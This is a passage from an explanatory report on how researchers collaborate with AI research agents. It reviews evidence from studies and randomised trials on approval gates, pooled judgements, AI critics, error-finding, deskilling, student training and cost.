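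A reviewer can also give advice at an approval gate. In *Agent Laboratory* (2025), a person reviews the work at the end of each stage and either accepts it or sends it back with notes.

| Average score from outside reviewers | Agents alone | With a person's guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Quality, out of 4 | 2.0 | 2.75 |
| Significance, out of 4 | 2.3 | 2.25 |
| Contribution, out of 4 | 2.1 | 2.13 |
| Overall, out of 10 | 3.8 | 4.38 |

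Papers accepted at NeurIPS had an average overall score of 5.85. Guidance from researchers helped the agents carry out the projects better but did not make the projects more important, and the researchers found it hard to get the agents to follow their vision. The samples were small. Agents wrote 15 papers alone and two with each researcher who guided them. The models, GPT-4o and OpenAI's early reasoning models, date from 2024.

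### Working apart and pooling the answers

The researcher and the agent can also answer the same question separately and then combine their answers. This keeps their answers independent, which matters because a person who reads the agent's ideas first may struggle to think of others.

Most of the evidence comes from fields other than research. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* reports a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses, in which mixed groups of people and AI models were more accurate than either alone because they made different mistakes. In the survey by Li and colleagues, variety produced the gain from aggregation for the same reason.

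A second screener catches more of the relevant studies that the first missed if the two tend to make different mistakes. If each misses 18 per cent of the relevant studies and their errors are independent, only about 3 per cent (0.18 × 0.18) will get past both. In the review of research on gaze, two runs of GPT-5.4 each missed nearly 18 per cent, and about 13 per cent got past both, because the same model tends to repeat its mistakes.

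Pooling suits forecasts, ratings and yes-or-no decisions, but nobody can average two research questions. The sociologist could instead write down some explanations before asking the agent for its own, then look closely at those that appear on only one list. Zhang similarly recommends finishing a first draft before reading the AI's.

### The agent as critic

The roles can also be reversed, with the researcher doing the work and the agent looking for faults. Scholar-skill can simulate three to seven reviewers, each with a different speciality. It sorts their objections by importance and by how easily the researcher can fix them, and marks those that several reviewers share. It then records whether the researcher accepts, rebuts or postpones each one.

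This looks like the safest arrangement. A false alarm wastes some time, and a missed flaw leaves the researcher no worse off, unless they checked less carefully because they expected the agent to find it.

An AI critic's overall verdict is of little use, however. The automated reviewers in *Agent Laboratory* gave its papers an average of 6.1 out of 10, above the average for accepted NeurIPS papers, while human reviewers gave them 3.8. Specific objections are more useful because the researcher can investigate them. If the agent points out that teenagers may have begun leaving when the council announced the closure, the sociologist can check when they left.

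### Trials of people working with AI

Some of the earliest evidence comes from a 2023 field experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues with management consultants, some of whom used GPT-4. According to Zhang, the model improved the consultants' work on tasks within its abilities and made it worse on a task outside them, because they relied on the model too much. The limits were also hard to see in advance. GPT-4 is now several generations old, so the particular tasks are of historical interest, but newer models have limits too.

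*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people working with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. If only performance mattered, letting the stronger of the two work alone would on average have been better.

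The average covers two opposite results. The combination of people and AI beat both by 0.46 when people were better than the AI, but fell 0.54 short of the AI alone when the AI was better. Both patterns appear in one set of experiments.

| Accuracy | People | AI | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

A person made the final decision in more than 95 per cent of the systems. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to overrule the AI, while people who are bad at it overrule the AI when it is right. If so, giving the researcher the final decision, as most of the arrangements above do, helps only while the researcher's judgement is better than the AI's.

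The combinations did better on tasks that involved creating something (a gain of 0.19, which could be chance) than on those that involved choosing between options (a loss of 0.27). Zhang recommends giving people and AI separate parts of a task in advance, but only three of the experiments did this. The gain in those three was 0.22, which could also be chance because there were so few experiments.

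*Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* disputes the discouraging average result. It reanalyses the same experiments and finds that most never told participants whether their answers were right, so they couldn't learn when to trust the AI. Combinations did somewhat better where participants got this feedback, although none of the experiments was designed to settle whether feedback helps. Upstream research gives feedback slowly, if at all, and a sociologist may wait five years to learn that a question was a bad one.

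*AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams* (Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest randomised trial with researchers, which had 288 participants in 103 teams. Each team had seven hours to reproduce the results of a published social science paper, find errors in its code and propose two further tests of its conclusions. Some teams worked without AI, and others used ChatGPT as they liked. In the AI-led teams, people had to pass everything through ChatGPT and were not allowed to read the paper, the code or the data themselves.

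| | People only | AI-assisted | AI-led |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reproduced the results | 94% | 91% | 37% |
| Major errors found per team | 1.70 | 0.74 | 0.23 |
| Minor errors found per team | 1.00 | 1.40 | 0.69 |
| Proposed two good further tests | 88% | 86% | 63% |

The teams used GPT-4 and GPT-4o during 2024, so the figure of 37 per cent is out of date. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026) reports on much newer systems. It is more worrying that the assisted teams found fewer than half as many major errors as the unassisted teams, because they could still read everything and use their own judgement. Brodeur and colleagues did not establish why this happened. The teams may have trusted ChatGPT too much, or lost time to prompting it. A stronger model might find the errors itself, but it might also make people less likely to look for them.

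The assisted teams did about as well as people alone at proposing further tests, the part of this trial closest to research design. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) describes another randomised study, but it also concerns reproducing finished papers, and all five participants were co-authors of the paper. None of these trials compared how researchers frame a question or build a theory with and without an agent.

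### Checking work that one no longer does

Checking an agent's work probably takes much of the expertise that doing it would have taken. The graders in the shadow evaluations found serious flaws in papers that agents had written without them, but those graders had spent months on the same questions. Zhang goes too far in arguing that delegation creates a "verification gap" because people can't reliably check work they took no part in. Referees regularly check such work, as the graders did.

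Researchers who stop doing a task may gradually lose expertise in it, which raises s, the share of errors they miss, in the cost rule. For the hard task, with p at 0.5 and L at 40, a researcher who misses a tenth of the errors has an expected total of 2 + 0.5 × (9 + 4) = 8.5 hours, so delegating is worthwhile. If years of delegation raise that share to four tenths, the total is 13 hours and delegating is no longer worthwhile, but by then the researcher may also be slower and less accurate by hand.

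Zhang recommends that researchers keep practising, for example by running their own literature search alongside the agent's or writing some sections without help. This seems sensible, though Zhang has no evidence on how much practice is enough. Another remedy is to make checking depend less on personal skill. Researchers can run the standard test that exposed the flaw in the insurance study without remembering how to calculate it by hand, but someone still has to know what the result means.

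The amount of checking can grow as well. Kinsella compares agents to a large team of research assistants whose work somebody has to verify, and finds that making tests easy to run encourages researchers to run many more of them. If a researcher tests 20 wrong ideas at the usual 5 per cent threshold, the chance that at least one looks right is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64 per cent.

### Training students

Doctoral students have traditionally learned by running regressions, coding interviews and writing literature reviews, and agents can now do a version of all three. Supervisors have less reason to give students these tasks, so students may never acquire the judgement that Zhang wants people to keep. Zhang suggests reserving some tasks for students until they have mastered them, and teaching them to use research methods to evaluate work as well as produce it. A student who has worked through a difference-in-differences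 study by hand is more likely to notice when an agent misuses the method.

The opposing case is that agents let students attempt more projects and more advanced methods. Zhang cites an experiment by Noy and Whitney Zhang in which ChatGPT helped weaker writers most. But the experiment measured what people produced with ChatGPT and did not test what they had learned once they stopped using it. Supervising agents may also be a skill. In the trial by Brodeur and colleagues, assisted teams with more AI experience seemed to find errors faster, though the groups were too small for this to be certain.

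### Who can afford it

Zhang puts the cost of scholar-skill at $20 a month for a subscription, or $5 to $15 for a full run through the API. That is a barrier for some researchers, though it is far less than the $3,000 of model credit each agent had in the shadow evaluations. Installing scholar-skill also takes some technical skill. Zhang set it up for 22 journals, mostly leading English-language ones, so it serves qualitative researchers and scholars in the Global South less well and sometimes gives them wrong advice.

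Agents can also reduce inequality, because a researcher with no assistants gains more from a cheap one than a professor who already has six. Kinsella is using agents on a project with 1.4 million parliamentary transcripts, and says that one person with a laptop can now do in months what used to take a team. *We Ran a Research Sprint With AI* reports that individuals with AI matched teams without it on innovation tasks at Procter & Gamble. Agents could narrow the gap between large and small departments but widen the one between researchers who can afford the best agents and those who can't. Zhang recommends using open models where possible and sharing prompts and tools, although scholar-skill itself is a plug-in for a commercial product.
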